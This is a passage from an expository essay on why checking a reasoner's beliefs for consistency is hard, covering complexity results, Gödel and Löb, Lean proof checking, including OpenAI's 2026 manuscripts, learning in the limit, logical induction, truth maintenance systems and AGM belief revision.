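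Solvers that handle thousands or millions of statements can still struggle with smaller problems. Suppose a program believes that each of 51 keys is in one of 50 lockers, and that no two keys share a locker. This involves only 2,550 basic statements, one for each combination of key and locker, and the beliefs can't all be true because there are more keys than lockers. But in 1985 Armin Haken proved that in resolution, the system of reasoning behind standard solvers, the shortest proof that such a set of beliefs is impossible grows exponentially with the number of lockers. Solvers with special methods for counting or symmetry can handle this example, but those methods don't help with some other hard cases.

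The worst-case result still matters to a designer who uses a solver. An audit needs a time limit, so it can end with "consistent", "inconsistent" or "unknown". The designer has to decide in advance how the system handles beliefs whose result is "unknown". Treating them as safe risks missing a conflict, but if the system refuses to use them, one hard audit could stop it from working.

Another option is to limit what the system can believe. If every belief is a simple fact, the denial of one, or a rule of the form "if A and B, then C", a program can test the whole store in time roughly proportional to its size, which can make a complete audit practical. The holiday example fits this pattern, but a belief like "the key is in one of nine lockers" does not, because it leaves several possibilities open.

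Everyday beliefs are probably closer to the easy cases than to the locker puzzle, since most interact with few others. But a solver can only test beliefs that someone has translated into logic. A language model's answers and intermediate claims are ordinary sentences, and mistranslating them can hide a real conflict or create a false one.

### Repairs, probabilities and general statements

Even a perfect consistency test would only detect errors, and the system would still have to decide which beliefs to give up. One sensible policy is to consider only minimal repairs, which remove no more beliefs than necessary. There may be several minimal repairs, so a cautious system could rely only on the beliefs that all of them preserve.

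Suppose an assistant believes that each of 20 shops is on the market square and that each opens on Sundays. It then learns that no shop on the square opens on Sundays. It can give up either belief about each shop, so there are 2^20 minimal repairs, or just over a million. The assistant can deal with each shop separately here, but that shortcut may fail if the conflicts overlap.

In 1992, Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob studied how hard it is to revise beliefs in the worst case. For most of the methods they considered, they proved that, on standard assumptions, deciding whether a statement follows from the revised beliefs is harder than testing consistency. Roughly speaking, even a program that could instantly test any set of beliefs for consistency might still need exponential time, because there would be so many possible repairs to consider. This gives designers some reason to prefer avoiding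 errors to repairing them later when each belief supports many others.

Treating beliefs as only probably true, as Chan suggested, doesn't remove the problem, because the probabilities must also be consistent with each other. Suppose an assistant gives a 60% chance that a shop is open, a 60% chance that it can cut keys, and a 10% chance that both are true. These probabilities are incoherent, because two claims that are each 60% likely must have at least a 20% chance of both being true.

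Testing a set of probabilities for coherence is at least as hard as testing beliefs for consistency, because consistency is the special case in which every belief has a probability of 1. If the probabilities of *m* statements are coherent, someone can prove it by spreading the total probability over at most *m* + 1 lines of the truth table. A computer can check that proof quickly, so testing for coherence is NP-complete too.

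A designer can also make incoherence impossible from the start. A Bayesian network stores the probability of each statement given the few others that directly influence it. These probabilities always define one coherent joint distribution, so the system never needs to check its beliefs for coherence. Using those beliefs can still require a lot of computation, however. Gregory Cooper showed in 1990 that calculating a probability from such a network can be as hard as any problem in NP.

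Consistency is even harder to check when beliefs include general statements. First-order logic adds "every", "some" and relations between things, so it can express beliefs such as "every shop has a supplier". Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every statement and every set of premises in this logic, whether the statement follows from the premises. Since beliefs are inconsistent exactly when a contradiction follows from them, no algorithm can decide consistency in every case either. Cherniak points out that the perfectly logical agent in standard theories of rationality would have to do what Church proved no algorithm can do. He was surprised to find no earlier discussion of this.

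A program can still search for contradictions by generating one proof after another. It will eventually find a contradiction if the beliefs are inconsistent, but if they are consistent, the search may go on forever, and the program has no general way to tell whether to keep looking.

Searching for an example that fits a set of beliefs doesn't always show whether they are consistent. Suppose a program believes that there is at least one message, that every message has a later reply, that no message is later than itself, and that if one message is later than a second, and the second is later than a third, then the first is later than the third. These beliefs can all be true together, but only if there are infinitely many messages. The program could test examples with one message, then two, and so on up to a million, without finding one that fits.

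A designer can avoid this problem by allowing only a fixed, finite list of things, which makes the audit possible in principle. But the audit may again be too slow, because with 1,000 people on the list, the single relation "trusts" becomes a million basic statements, one for each ordered pair. Gödel's theorem about systems that try to prove their own consistency is a separate result, which limits even a system with unlimited time.

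### Beliefs in separate files

*Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory* (Cherniak, 1983) argues that people get by without checking all their beliefs because of how memory is organised, and that this organisation makes some inconsistency unavoidable.

He starts from a standard model in psychology. Short-term memory holds about six items, each for less than half a minute unless the person rehearses it. Long-term memory has no practical limit, but its contents are mostly inactive. A belief has to enter short-term memory before the person can reason with it or compare it with another belief. So people can notice a conflict only when the beliefs involved are active at the same time.

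A person deciding what to do has to recall the few relevant beliefs from a huge store. Searching the whole store would take too long, and recalling beliefs at random would be useless. Cherniak concludes that long-term memory has to group beliefs by subject, so that a person can search one group and have a good chance of finding what matters. This grouping leads to mistakes, because two related beliefs may be in different groups.

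In one of Cherniak's examples, a man called Smith holds a lit match near a petrol tank to see whether it is empty. Smith knows that a flame can ignite petrol, but this belief is in his file on ways to start fires, and he looked for the match in his file on ways to get light. Cherniak gives a similar explanation for a delay in the discovery of penicillin. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming's discovery, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures, and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They didn't consider that the moulds might be releasing something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had stored one fact as practical advice about contamination and the other as theory.

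He thinks memory cannot work without such mistakes, and writes that "Global rationality requires some local irrationality." He argues that this applies to any creature, human or not, with a small active memory and a large inactive one.

The part of the argument about slow recall is weaker for a computer than for Smith, because a computer can search a million stored sentences for the word "petrol" in a moment. But it would still have to work out which combinations of those sentences conflict. Files help with this too, as a simple calculation shows.

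Suppose a system has 100 independent propositions. A single truth table for all of them has 2^100 lines, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A computer checking a billion lines per second would need about 40 trillion years. If the system instead divides the propositions into ten files of ten, each file needs a table of 2^10 lines. The ten tables have 10,240 lines in total, which the same computer could check in about 10 microseconds.

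The drawback is that the system never compares propositions from different files. Of the 4,950 pairs that the 100 propositions form, only 450, or about 9%, lie within a file. Of the 161,700 groups of three, fewer than 1% do. If conflicts were equally likely to arise between any propositions, checking the files separately would miss nearly all of them. Filing by subject works only because beliefs about the same subject are more likely to conflict.

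### How large to make the files

Larger files catch more conflicts but take longer to check. For the same 100 propositions, the numbers are as follows.

| Propositions in each file | Number of files | Total lines to check | Share of pairs within a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 640 | 4% |
| 10 | 10 | 10,240 | 9% |
| 20 | 5 | about 5.2 million | 19% |
| 50 | 2 | about 2.3 × 10^15 | 49% |
| 100 | 1 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 100% |

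At a billion lines per second, checking files of 20 takes about five thousandths of a second, and checking files of 50 takes 26 days. A solver would often make larger files practical to check, but a designer could not count on that in every case.

Cherniak describes the same kind of trade-off for recall. If the files are too large, searching one takes nearly as long as searching the whole memory, but if they are too small, the person is likely to open the wrong one. Putting small files inside larger ones reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. He also thinks that extreme division would undermine the idea of a single believer. Too many tiny files would turn the beliefs into unrelated fragments, while a few large and strictly separate ones would be more like a split personality.

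The files don't have to be completely separate. Smith would have been safer if his belief about the match had been in both. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek treats beliefs as answers to questions that are connected by their themes, and rejects the idea of isolated compartments. In his example, Joe knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but he hasn't put these facts together. When he wonders whether he is free on Wednesday evening, he finds nothing in his diary and concludes that he is. His beliefs are now inconsistent, because he checked his diary instead of asking himself what he already knew about Wednesday.

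There is also experimental evidence that people can hold conflicting beliefs about a single subject. In *Do Whales Have Hair?*, Sommer and Lombrozo gave 500 adults in the United States one of four sets of three related questions. In one set, some people were asked whether whales have hair before they were asked whether whales are mammals and whether all mammals have hair. Others answered the questions in reverse order, so the relevant facts were fresh in their minds when they reached the question about whales and hair. Across the four sets, 20.5% of people gave inconsistent answers when the relevant facts came last, compared with 8% when they came first.

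All the participants then saw their answers together and could change them. People with inconsistent answers were more likely to make changes, and about 70% of everyone who made changes revised an answer that had caused an inconsistency. This suggests that people often keep inconsistent beliefs because they haven't considered them together, even when the beliefs are about one familiar topic. Sommer and Lombrozo therefore think that inconsistency is normal in a large set of beliefs and that consistency is what needs explaining.

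The experiment supports selective checking, but the researchers had already picked out three questions that belonged together. A system with thousands of beliefs would have to find such groups itself, which is the hard part. Even in the helpful order, only 39% of people gave answers that were both consistent and correct, compared with 27% in the other order.

### Choosing what to check

A system that can't check everything has to choose what to check, and it can choose badly. Cherniak treats this choice as part of the more general problem of deciding what to inquire about. Like any other action, an inquiry uses resources and has risks and benefits, and nobody can be sure beforehand that it will be worthwhile. Finding out for certain would often require carrying out the inquiry.

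Immanuel Kant thought it absurd to demand proof that an inquiry will be useful before starting it, and considered excessive curiosity much less harmful than that demand. Cherniak replies that someone who followed every line of inquiry could waste a lifetime collecting useless facts. People can often judge roughly whether a topic is relevant to what they are doing, and these judgements must be better than chance for them to act sensibly. But careful judgement takes effort. If people first had to investigate whether each inquiry was worthwhile, they would have to investigate whether that investigation was worthwhile, and so on forever. Cherniak thinks that evolution has ended this regress in people by making some inquiries automatic.

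The designer of a machine has to use some fixed rules to decide which beliefs it checks. For example, an assistant could automatically check the beliefs that its current plan depends on and compare each new belief with others about the same shop. Such rules focus effort where an error would do the most damage, but they also miss some errors. If the rules never bring together the beliefs about matches and petrol, running them more often will not help.

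Random checking can cover part of this gap. In the example with ten files, a system that compared 45 of the 4,500 pairs across files each day, without repeating any, would take 50 days on average to reach a given conflicting pair. That may be soon enough for a mistake about a shop's opening hours, but it is far too slow for Smith and his match. Checking random pairs would also miss conflicts that arise only among three or more beliefs.

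The complexity results rule out a complete audit as a general solution, at least for systems whose beliefs can take any logical form. Selective audits can still be useful, even if they miss some conflicts. How many they miss depends on where the conflicts are, which can't be determined for a particular system from worst-case theorems. For example, if 90% of a system's conflicts lie within its ten files, checking 10,240 lines will find 90% of them.

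## Theorems on self-verification and on changing one's mind

A reasoner with unlimited time could complete any finite check of its beliefs, but it still could not prove everything about itself. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published two theorems about formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. The second theorem concerns whether such a system can prove its own consistency.

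### What Gödel and Löb ruled out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* states roughly that if a consistent system *F* can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then *F* cannot prove its own consistency. This result, the second incompleteness theorem, also assumes that a computer can recognise *F*'s axioms and check whether a proof follows the rules.

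The theorem requires *F* to include some arithmetic so that *F* can express claims about its own proofs. We can code every statement and every proof as a number, so "*F* never proves a contradiction" becomes a claim about numbers. The theorem also requires *F* to be consistent, because in standard logic an inconsistent system proves everything, including the false statement that it is consistent. If a system that met the theorem's other conditions proved its own consistency, we would know that it was inconsistent.

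Gödel's proof uses a sentence *G* that is true exactly when *F* has no proof of *G*. Suppose *F* proved *G*. Then *F* could also prove that *G* has a proof, which contradicts *G*. So if *F* is consistent, it does not prove *G*. *Gödel's theorems* (Detlefsen 1998) explains that the proof of the second theorem carries out this argument inside *F*, so *F* can prove "if *F* is consistent, then *G*". If *F* could also prove its own consistency, it could prove *G*, which no consistent *F* can do.

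A designer cannot avoid this by giving the system a general rule that whatever it proves is true. Under such a rule, the system would accept "if the system can prove *S*, then *S* is true" for every statement *S*. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that a system of this kind can prove such a conditional only when it can already prove *S* itself. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has been neither proved nor refuted. If *F* could prove "if *F* proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true", it could also prove the conjecture.

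Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's. Suppose *F* proves "if *F* proves *S*, then *S*", and let *F*⁺ be *F* with "*S* is false" added as an axiom. *F*⁺ proves that *S* is false, so it also proves that *F* does not prove *S*. But *F*⁺ is inconsistent only if *F* proves *S*, so *F*⁺ has proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, *F*⁺ must then be inconsistent, which means that *F* proves *S*.

A system that assumed its own reliability by adding the rule for every statement to its axioms would therefore prove every statement, true or false, and so become inconsistent.

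These results still allow several kinds of checking. A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is consistent, as standard set theory does for ordinary arithmetic. This helps only someone who trusts the stronger system, which cannot prove its own consistency either. A system can also check any single proof it has produced, or go through all proofs of up to a million symbols and confirm that none ends in a contradiction.

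The theorems are also about formal proof, and a reasoner can have other good evidence that it is reliable, such as a long record of correct predictions. They do not apply to a phone assistant's finite list of opening hours, which a computer with enough time can check for consistency. They do not directly limit a language model either, because it is not a consistent system with fixed axioms.

### A small checker for a large prover

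Proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking mathematical proofs, rely on checking single results. In the 1970s Robin Milner designed a system called LCF in which only a small part of the program could create theorems. The rest of the program could search for proofs by any method, but every step had to pass through that small part. Lean, a programming language now popular with mathematicians, has a similar design, in which a small checker called the kernel tests each finished proof against fixed rules.

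The prover can then be large, complicated and often wrong. Suppose a language model produces a valid proof of some theorem once in every 50 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the model has a 98% chance of producing at least one valid proof in 200. About 196 of the 200 will be invalid, but the kernel will reject them.

This design avoids errors by having the kernel detect the prover's mistakes before they enter the system's store of theorems. Unlike a default conclusion about an ostrich, a valid mathematical proof stays valid whatever the system learns next, so one check is enough. The kernel may still reject a correct idea because a step is missing, which someone then has to supply.

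A person does not have to follow the whole argument either. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, by Lean's creator, de Moura, describes how a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean to verify a proof about which the mathematician Peter Scholze still had "some small lingering doubts". The team made only minor corrections and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. De Moura adds that when someone changes a definition, Lean identifies which proofs no longer work, which makes errors much easier to locate.

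The kernel is a program and may contain mistakes, but it is small enough for several people to write independent versions and compare the results. The Lean website describes one such public comparison, the Lean Kernel Arena. Lean's rules could also be inconsistent. In 2019 Mario Carneiro proved that the rules of an earlier version are consistent if standard set theory with certain extra axioms is consistent, which is the kind of outside check Gödel's theorem permits.

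This works only for claims that someone can state in the system's language and derive from its axioms. A kernel could check that "the shop is open at 7:40" follows from a directory listing, but not whether the listing was out of date.

### Manuscripts with and without Lean proofs

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was providing Lean versions of "many of the proofs".

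The share of results with Lean proofs depends on whether one counts main results or solved problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports about 42% of the main results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34%. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs might contain mistakes.

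OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had a Lean proof, as thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Lean's kernel would have rejected an argument that depended on the wrong sign.

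This is only weak evidence for using checkers. One mistake caused all three withdrawals, and most of the results had no Lean proof, so a mistake in a result picked at random would probably have been in one without a Lean proof. Mathematicians may also have looked harder at the unchecked results. Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says an internal audit at OpenAI found it, while Infobae credits outside experts. Fakti.bg also reports that OpenAI revised 14 other papers, some to correct proofs and others to clarify what they claimed or assumed.

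A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right, because the kernel checks only the Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with the theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 at *x* = 0, whereas the original expression gives 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted that proof without ever checking the false one.

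They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. To bound certain derivatives of one function, the paper uses up to four more derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs five, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), and OpenAI thinks its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

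The damage is greater when the translation changes the theorem itself. Suppose a text defines *n* as the smallest whole number that is not the sum of two whole numbers, counting zero as a whole number. No such number exists, because every number is the sum of itself and zero. But Lean's standard library defines the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers as 0. A translation that uses this convention sets *n* to 0 without warning, and the kernel then accepts proofs about a number that the original text failed to define.

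So someone still has to check that the Lean statement is the intended one. This can take far less work than checking the proof. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes a release that lists its twelve main results separately, so a reader can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Someone can also write the Lean statement before anyone searches for a proof, in a "challenge file" with the proof left blank. This stops the prover from changing the question, but Rute (2025) warns in a discussion among Lean users that the statement in the file may be wrong.

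Such mistakes can be common in large automatic translations. In spring 2026 Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. For one of the books, it claimed to have translated 56% of the target statements. Bastounis and colleagues quote a Lean user who examined that book and judged that none of the translated statements was accurate.

### Answers that a machine can take back

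A checker is no help with a question if the prover never finds a proof. One such question is whether a given program will halt or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no machine can decide this for every program. His result assumes that the machine must give one answer and stop.

In 1965 Mark Gold and Hilary Putnam independently studied machines that may change their answers. A machine settles a question in the limit if it changes its answer only finitely many times and its last answer is right. It does not have to announce which answer is the last. For the halting question, a very simple method is enough:

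1. Answer "runs forever".
2. Run the program for one step.
3. If it has halted, change the answer to "halts" and never change it again.
4. Otherwise, keep the answer and return to step 2.

Suppose we use this method on two programs, one of which halts at step 1,000.

| Steps completed | Answer for the program that halts | Answer for the program that never halts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | runs forever | runs forever |
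| 999 | runs forever | runs forever |
| 1,000 | halts | runs forever |
| 1,000,000 | halts | runs forever |

The method retracts its answer once for the program that halts and never for the other, and both final answers are right. We know the answer "halts" is final as soon as it appears, because the program has halted. But no amount of waiting can show that "runs forever" is final. If some test could always recognise when "runs forever" was final, the method and the test together would decide the halting question, which Turing proved impossible.

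The uncertainty can last a long time. One example is a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts if it finds an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which would be an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Researchers have tested every even number up to 4 × 10^18 without finding one. If the conjecture is true, the answer "runs forever" was right from the start, but the method cannot establish this by running the program.

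Outside knowledge can sometimes make the answer final. In 2024 an online collaboration proved, and checked with the proof assistant Coq, that every Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with five states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, either halts within 47,176,870 steps or never halts. For these machines the method can stop after that many steps, but no program can calculate such a step limit for Turing machines of every size.

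Gold and Putnam's result gives a strong reason to let a machine correct itself. A machine that waits for certainty can answer "halts" when a program halts, but it can never answer for some programs that don't. A machine that may retract its answer once per program is eventually right about all programs. Until then, some of its answers will be wrong, and there is no fixed limit on how long they stay wrong.

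The same method works for the consistency of general statements, which no algorithm can decide in every case. The machine answers "consistent", searches for a contradiction, and changes its answer if it finds one. It can do this even for its own axioms. Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent system from proving its own consistency, but the system can still answer "consistent" and withdraw that answer later.

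Some questions are too hard even for a machine that can revise its answers. Bastounis and colleagues discuss a definition that picks out the smallest number *n* for which a given equation has no whole-number solution. To translate it faithfully, a program must determine whether any such *n* exists. It could propose *n* = 0, search for a solution, move on to *n* = 1 if it found one, and so on. If every *n* has a solution, it will keep changing its proposal forever. Bastounis and colleagues note that no program could answer this question for every equation, even if it could solve the halting problem. Gold and Putnam showed that machines that revise their answers can settle exactly the questions that a machine with answers to the halting problem could decide, so no machine that revises its answers can settle this question for every equation either.

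### Counting retractions

If several methods all reach the truth in the limit, a designer needs another way to choose between them. Formal learning theory, the study of which methods find the truth and how efficiently, often compares them by the number of times each retracts an answer. After a retraction, the system has to repair whatever it built on the old answer, as OpenAI did when it lost three manuscripts to a single sign error.

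For the halting question, "runs forever" is a better first answer than "halts". A machine that starts with "halts" must eventually switch to "runs forever" if the program keeps running, since otherwise it would be wrong forever about some programs. The program may then halt, which forces a second retraction.

Other questions need more retractions. Suppose a machine watches a program's output and must work out whether the program will print exactly one line. It should start with "no", change to "yes" after the first line, and change back to "no" if a second line appears. No method that relies only on the output can guarantee fewer than two retractions. If nothing appears, the machine must eventually answer "no". The program can wait until then to print its first line, wait again until the machine answers "yes", and then print a second.

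The philosopher Kevin Kelly has used such arguments to defend a preference for simple hypotheses. He argues that a method that adopts the simplest hypothesis compatible with the evidence avoids unnecessary retractions before reaching the truth. His argument does not require the world to be simple, but it depends on treating retractions as worth avoiding.

A count of retractions, like James's two laws, leaves out how long a false belief lasts. Some versions of the theory also consider when retractions occur. But no method for the halting question can guarantee that it will correct its errors by a deadline computed in advance, because such a guarantee would again make the question decidable.

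### Probabilities for unproved statements

A machine that answers only "halts" or "runs forever" does not indicate how confident it should be in the meantime. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns a probability to every mathematical statement and revises these probabilities each day as a theorem prover finds more proofs.

"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probability for a statement as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders buy and sell tickets at these prices, using strategies that a program can calculate quickly. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. Suppose the reasoner kept charging 40 cents for tickets on statements of a kind that always turned out to be provable. A trader who noticed the pattern could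 keep buying the tickets and make unlimited profits, so a logical inductor must eventually raise the price.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability a logical inductor assigns to each statement converges. The limit is 1 if the prover can prove the statement and 0 if it can refute it, and the limiting probabilities are coherent. A logical inductor can also learn a pattern long before it has the proofs. If a program can quickly list a series of theorems, the probability the inductor assigns to the *n*th theorem on day *n* approaches 1, even if proving that theorem would take far longer than *n* days. If certain distant digits of pi look random to every fast method of prediction, the probability the inductor assigns to the next one being a 7 approaches 10%.

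A logical inductor can also trust itself to some extent. Roughly, its current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability being at least 90%, is already about 90% or more. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the trust is approximate, improves only over time, and concerns probabilities, not proofs. Gödel's theorem still applies, so if the prover uses the standard axioms of arithmetic, the inductor's probability that those axioms are consistent settles strictly between 0 and 1. A simple method that answers "consistent" until it finds a contradiction would be right from the start, but it would give no measure of confidence.

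The guarantees about speed are much weaker. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm is far too slow for practical use. A reasoner can also give absurd probabilities for the first billion days and still be a logical inductor, because the definition depends only on what happens in the long run. No program can calculate, for every statement, a day by which its probability will be close to its final value. If one could, we could tell whether a statement was provable or refutable by checking its probability on that day, but logicians have proved that no program can separate provable statements from refutable ones in every case.

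## Programs that record the reasons for each belief

When a machine withdraws an answer, it also has to find whatever it concluded from that answer. In the 1970s, researchers began to write programs that store each belief with its reasons, so that the programs can follow those records when something changes.

The best-known example is the truth maintenance system that Jon Doyle published in 1979. It works alongside a problem solver, a separate program that draws conclusions and sends each one to Doyle's system with the reason for it. Doyle's system records the reasons and works out which conclusions still have support.

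### Reasons and labels

Doyle's program stores each statement as a node and labels it IN if the program has at least one reason for it that currently holds, or OUT if it has none. The labels don't record whether a statement is true or false. If the program has no information about a shop, "the shop is open" and "the shop is closed" are both OUT. A statement labeled IN may be false if, for example, the reason for it is an old directory listing. In *Some Theories of Reasoned Assumptions*, Doyle (1983) calls the program a reason maintenance system, which is a more accurate name because the program never compares a statement with the world.

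A reason, or justification, contains two lists of statements. It holds when everything on the first list is IN and everything on the second is OUT. Doyle reads such a reason as "*A* without *B* gives *C*". A premise has a reason with two empty lists, so it is always IN.

The second list lets the program make assumptions. It can conclude from a directory listing that a shop closes at eight, as long as it has no reason to think the listing is out of date. Doyle compares such assumptions to James's will to believe. He thinks the best way to follow James's law "Shun Error!" is "conscientious correction rather than intellectual cowardice", so a program may accept an uncertain belief as long as it corrects any mistakes it finds.

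### One retraction by hand

Suppose the assistant has the six statements below. Then the shop posts new opening hours on its website, which gives the assistant a reason to believe statement 2.

| Statement | Reason | Label before | Label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The directory gives the closing time as eight | Premise | IN | IN |
| 2. The directory listing is out of date | None at first, then the website | OUT | IN |
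| 3. The shop closes at eight | 1 is IN and 2 is OUT | IN | OUT |
| 4. The owner can get a key cut at 7:40 | 3 is IN | IN | OUT |
| 5. The owner has a dinner in town at eight | Premise | IN | IN |
| 6. The owner should catch the 7:15 bus | 4 is IN, or 5 is IN | IN | IN |

The program relabels the statements as follows:

1. It changes statement 2 to IN, follows the recorded reasons forward to statements 3, 4 and 6, and removes their labels.
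2. It labels statement 3 OUT, because its only reason requires statement 2 to be OUT.
3. It labels statement 4 OUT, because its only reason was statement 3.
4. It labels statement 6 IN, because the dinner is still a reason to catch the bus.

The program does not have to relabel statements 1 and 5, or any other belief that does not depend on statement 2. It also keeps the reasons for the statements it has withdrawn. If the new hours turn out to be for another branch, statement 2 goes OUT again, and statements 3 and 4 come back without the problem solver deriving them again. The program does not work out the new closing time, which is the problem solver's job.

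Removing the labels first prevents beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. Suppose the program has recorded "the shop closes at eight" as a reason for "the shop keeps late hours", and vice versa. If it only checked whether each belief still had a reason, both would survive the loss of the directory listing. Doyle's program labels a belief IN only if it can trace the belief's support to reasons outside the circle.

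Sometimes the recorded reasons allow more than one set of accepted beliefs. In an example from Doyle, a program has one rule for assuming that a Republican is not a pacifist and another for assuming that a Quaker is, and each applies unless there is reason to think otherwise. For someone who is both, the program can accept either conclusion and reject the other. Its choice may depend only on which rule it applies first.

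### From a contradiction to its assumptions

In the worked example, the website showed which belief had failed. Often a program has conflicting beliefs and nothing to show which is wrong, as when the map service marks the shop as closed at 7:15 and the assistant believes it is open until eight. The problem solver has to report that these beliefs can't both be true. Doyle's program then creates a node for the contradiction and traces the recorded reasons back to assumptions, which are beliefs that depend on something being OUT.

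Here it finds two assumptions. The closing time depends on having no reason to think the listing is out of date, and the map's report depends on having no reason to think the map shows the wrong branch. The program records that these assumptions cannot both hold, then picks one and creates a reason for the statement that had been OUT. If it picks the assumption about the listing, "the listing is out of date" becomes IN, which leads to the retraction in the table.

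Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman had used this method, called dependency-directed backtracking, in a 1977 program that analysed electronic circuits. The usual alternative was to undo the most recent choice first. Suppose the assistant assumed that the listing was current and then made ten unrelated yes-or-no choices about its owner's evening. A program that undid the latest choice first could try all 1,024 combinations of those choices before it reconsidered the listing, while a program that recorded its reasons would reconsider the listing and the map first.

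Recording the reasons for each belief only partly solves the problem of locating an error. It can narrow the search from thousands of beliefs to two, but the recorded reasons do not show which of the two is wrong.

### Several sets of assumptions at once

Doyle's program keeps one current set of beliefs and has to relabel them whenever it changes an assumption. In 1986 Johan de Kleer published an assumption-based version that avoids this by labeling each statement with the sets of assumptions under which it holds.

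Let *L* be the assumption that the listing is current, and *M* the assumption that the map shows the right branch. "The shop is open at 7:15" then has the label {*L*}, and "the shop is closed at 7:15" has the label {*M*}. The program records that the assumptions in {*L*, *M*} cannot all be true, but it does not have to choose between them. A planner can work out what would happen in each case and switch between the cases without relabelling anything. This is useful for diagnosing a faulty machine, where each assumption is that one component works and the engineer wants to compare many possible faults.

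The labels can become enormous, even though the program keeps only the smallest sets of assumptions that support each statement. Suppose two directories list the same 20 shops as open on Sundays, and the assistant treats each entry as a separate assumption. The belief that all 20 shops are open needs one entry for each shop, from either directory. There are 2^20 ways to choose these entries, so the belief's label contains more than a million sets, whereas in Doyle's system the label would be IN.

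### Minimal change

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson took a more abstract approach, asking what conditions any rational change of belief should meet, whatever method produces it. Their theory, known as AGM after their initials, has three operations (Almeida and Casals, *From Doyle to AGM*, 2026). Expansion adds a belief without removing any, contraction removes beliefs, and revision adds a belief while removing others that conflict with it.

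AGM assumes an ideal reasoner who believes everything that follows logically from its beliefs. The main postulates for revising those beliefs with a new statement *p* are:

- **Closure:** the new set of beliefs contains everything that follows from it.
- **Success:** the new set contains *p*.
- **Inclusion:** the new set contains nothing that does not follow from the old beliefs together with *p*.
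- **Vacuity:** if *p* is consistent with the old beliefs, the reasoner keeps all of them.
- **Consistency:** the new set is consistent, unless *p* contradicts itself.
- **Extensionality:** two logically equivalent statements lead to the same new set.

Two further postulates cover learning *p* and *q* together. The result should be the same as revising by *p* and then adding *q*, as long as *q* is consistent with the revised beliefs.

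These postulates are based on minimal change, which means giving up no more than necessary. An example from *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters. An agent has a plan for two projects and a joint release that requires both, then learns that an audit receipt for one project is invalid. If getting the whole plan wrong counts as a loss of 1, leaving the plan alone has an expected loss of 1/4. Correcting only the parts that depend on the receipt reduces the loss to zero. Resetting both projects has an expected loss of 1/8, because half the time the agent repeats work it had already finished.

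When several minimal repairs are possible, the choice between them in AGM depends on a ranking of how unwilling the reasoner is to give up each belief. Almeida and Casals note that the theory offers little guidance on where this ranking comes from. AGM revision is also intractable in the worst case.

The success postulate is a poor rule for an assistant with unreliable sources because it requires the assistant to accept any new information, even an error from a map.

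AGM also has a postulate for contraction, called recovery, that shows the drawback of ignoring reasons. It requires that if a reasoner gives up a belief and then adds it back, all the old beliefs return. Suppose an assistant reads that a shop sells brass padlocks and concludes that it sells padlocks. It then learns that the page was about another shop, so it gives up the belief that this shop sells padlocks, and with it the belief that the shop sells brass ones. Later a friend mentions that the shop sells padlocks. Recovery requires the assistant to believe again that they are brass, though its only evidence was a page about a different shop. A program that had recorded the page as its reason for that belief would not restore it.

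### Harman's objection to keeping reasons

Gilbert Harman argued in his 1986 book *Change in View* that people should not try to keep track of the reasons for their beliefs. Memory is limited, and he advised against cluttering it with things one is unlikely to need. People have also forgotten how they learned most of what they know, so they would have to give up nearly all their beliefs if they could keep only those whose reasons they remember.

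Harman proposed a weaker rule, that someone should stop believing something when she believes her reasons for it were no good. She may keep the belief if she has merely forgotten her reasons.

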